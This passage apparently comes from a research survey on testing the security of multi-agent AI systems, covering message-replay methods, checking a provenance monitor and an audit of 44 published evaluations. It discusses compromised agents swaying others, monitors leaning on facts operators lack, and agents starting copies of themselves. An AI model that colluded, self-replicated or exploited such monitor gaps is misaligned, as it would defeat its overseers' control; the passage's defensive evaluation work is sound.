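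EDGE holds tool outputs fixed, which prevents changes in a database or website from affecting the result. But this also hides any influence that passes through a tool. If A's message made C look up a different customer, a replay with the old search result would miss the effect. Removing one message at a time can also miss a cause, because another message may contain the same argument, as Chidichimo found with redundant messages.

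When the harm depends on how agents in a group relate to each other, as with the three agents that review Alpha's bids, the tester has to replay the whole group. The tester could compare the agents' votes when two of them can exchange messages beforehand with their votes when those two can't.

The tester can use the same method on the monitor, which may give the right answer in a test for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. Suppose a provenance monitor correctly raises an alarm when C works for Gamma. The tester hides the register of principals and runs the monitor again on the same trace. If the alarm remains and the explanation still names the wrong recipient, the monitor had another source for that fact or was guessing.

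### What 44 published evaluations did

Few published evaluations include such comparisons. Of the 197 works that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 44 mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems:

| What the evaluation needed or recorded | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Tested a failure that could be compared with a single agent | 21, of which 6 made the comparison |
| Needed a comparison that kept the group and varied a relation | 36, of which 12 had one |
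| Recorded full traces | 20, of which 1 gave an explicit dependency graph |
| Kept the membership of the group fixed | 42 of 44 |

The first two rows add up to more than 44 because one work can study several kinds of failure. In the 15 works that could have used a single agent for comparison but didn't, the attacks may be just as effective without interaction between agents. A company that read these results as evidence about coordination might buy a monitor for the links between agents when it needed better protection for each agent.

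The Agent-BOM paper is the only work with a dependency graph. The other 19 works with full traces may well contain the information needed to build one, but a reader would have to reconstruct which event depended on which. Only 16 of the 44 evaluations tested a defence as well as an attack or failure, so the audit describes research on multi-agent security more than research on detectors. Only 18 reported exactly how many agents took part, which makes the others difficult to repeat.

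Fixed membership makes an experiment easier to control, but it lets a detector rely on facts that an operator may not have, such as the number of compromised agents in BlindGuard's tests. If agents can start copies of themselves, even the share of compromised agents can change during a run. The two works without fixed membership allowed only limited creation of new agents, under one administrator. A test for agents from several companies would also need new agents with unverified identities, permissions withdrawn partway through, and agents that leave while others still hold their data.
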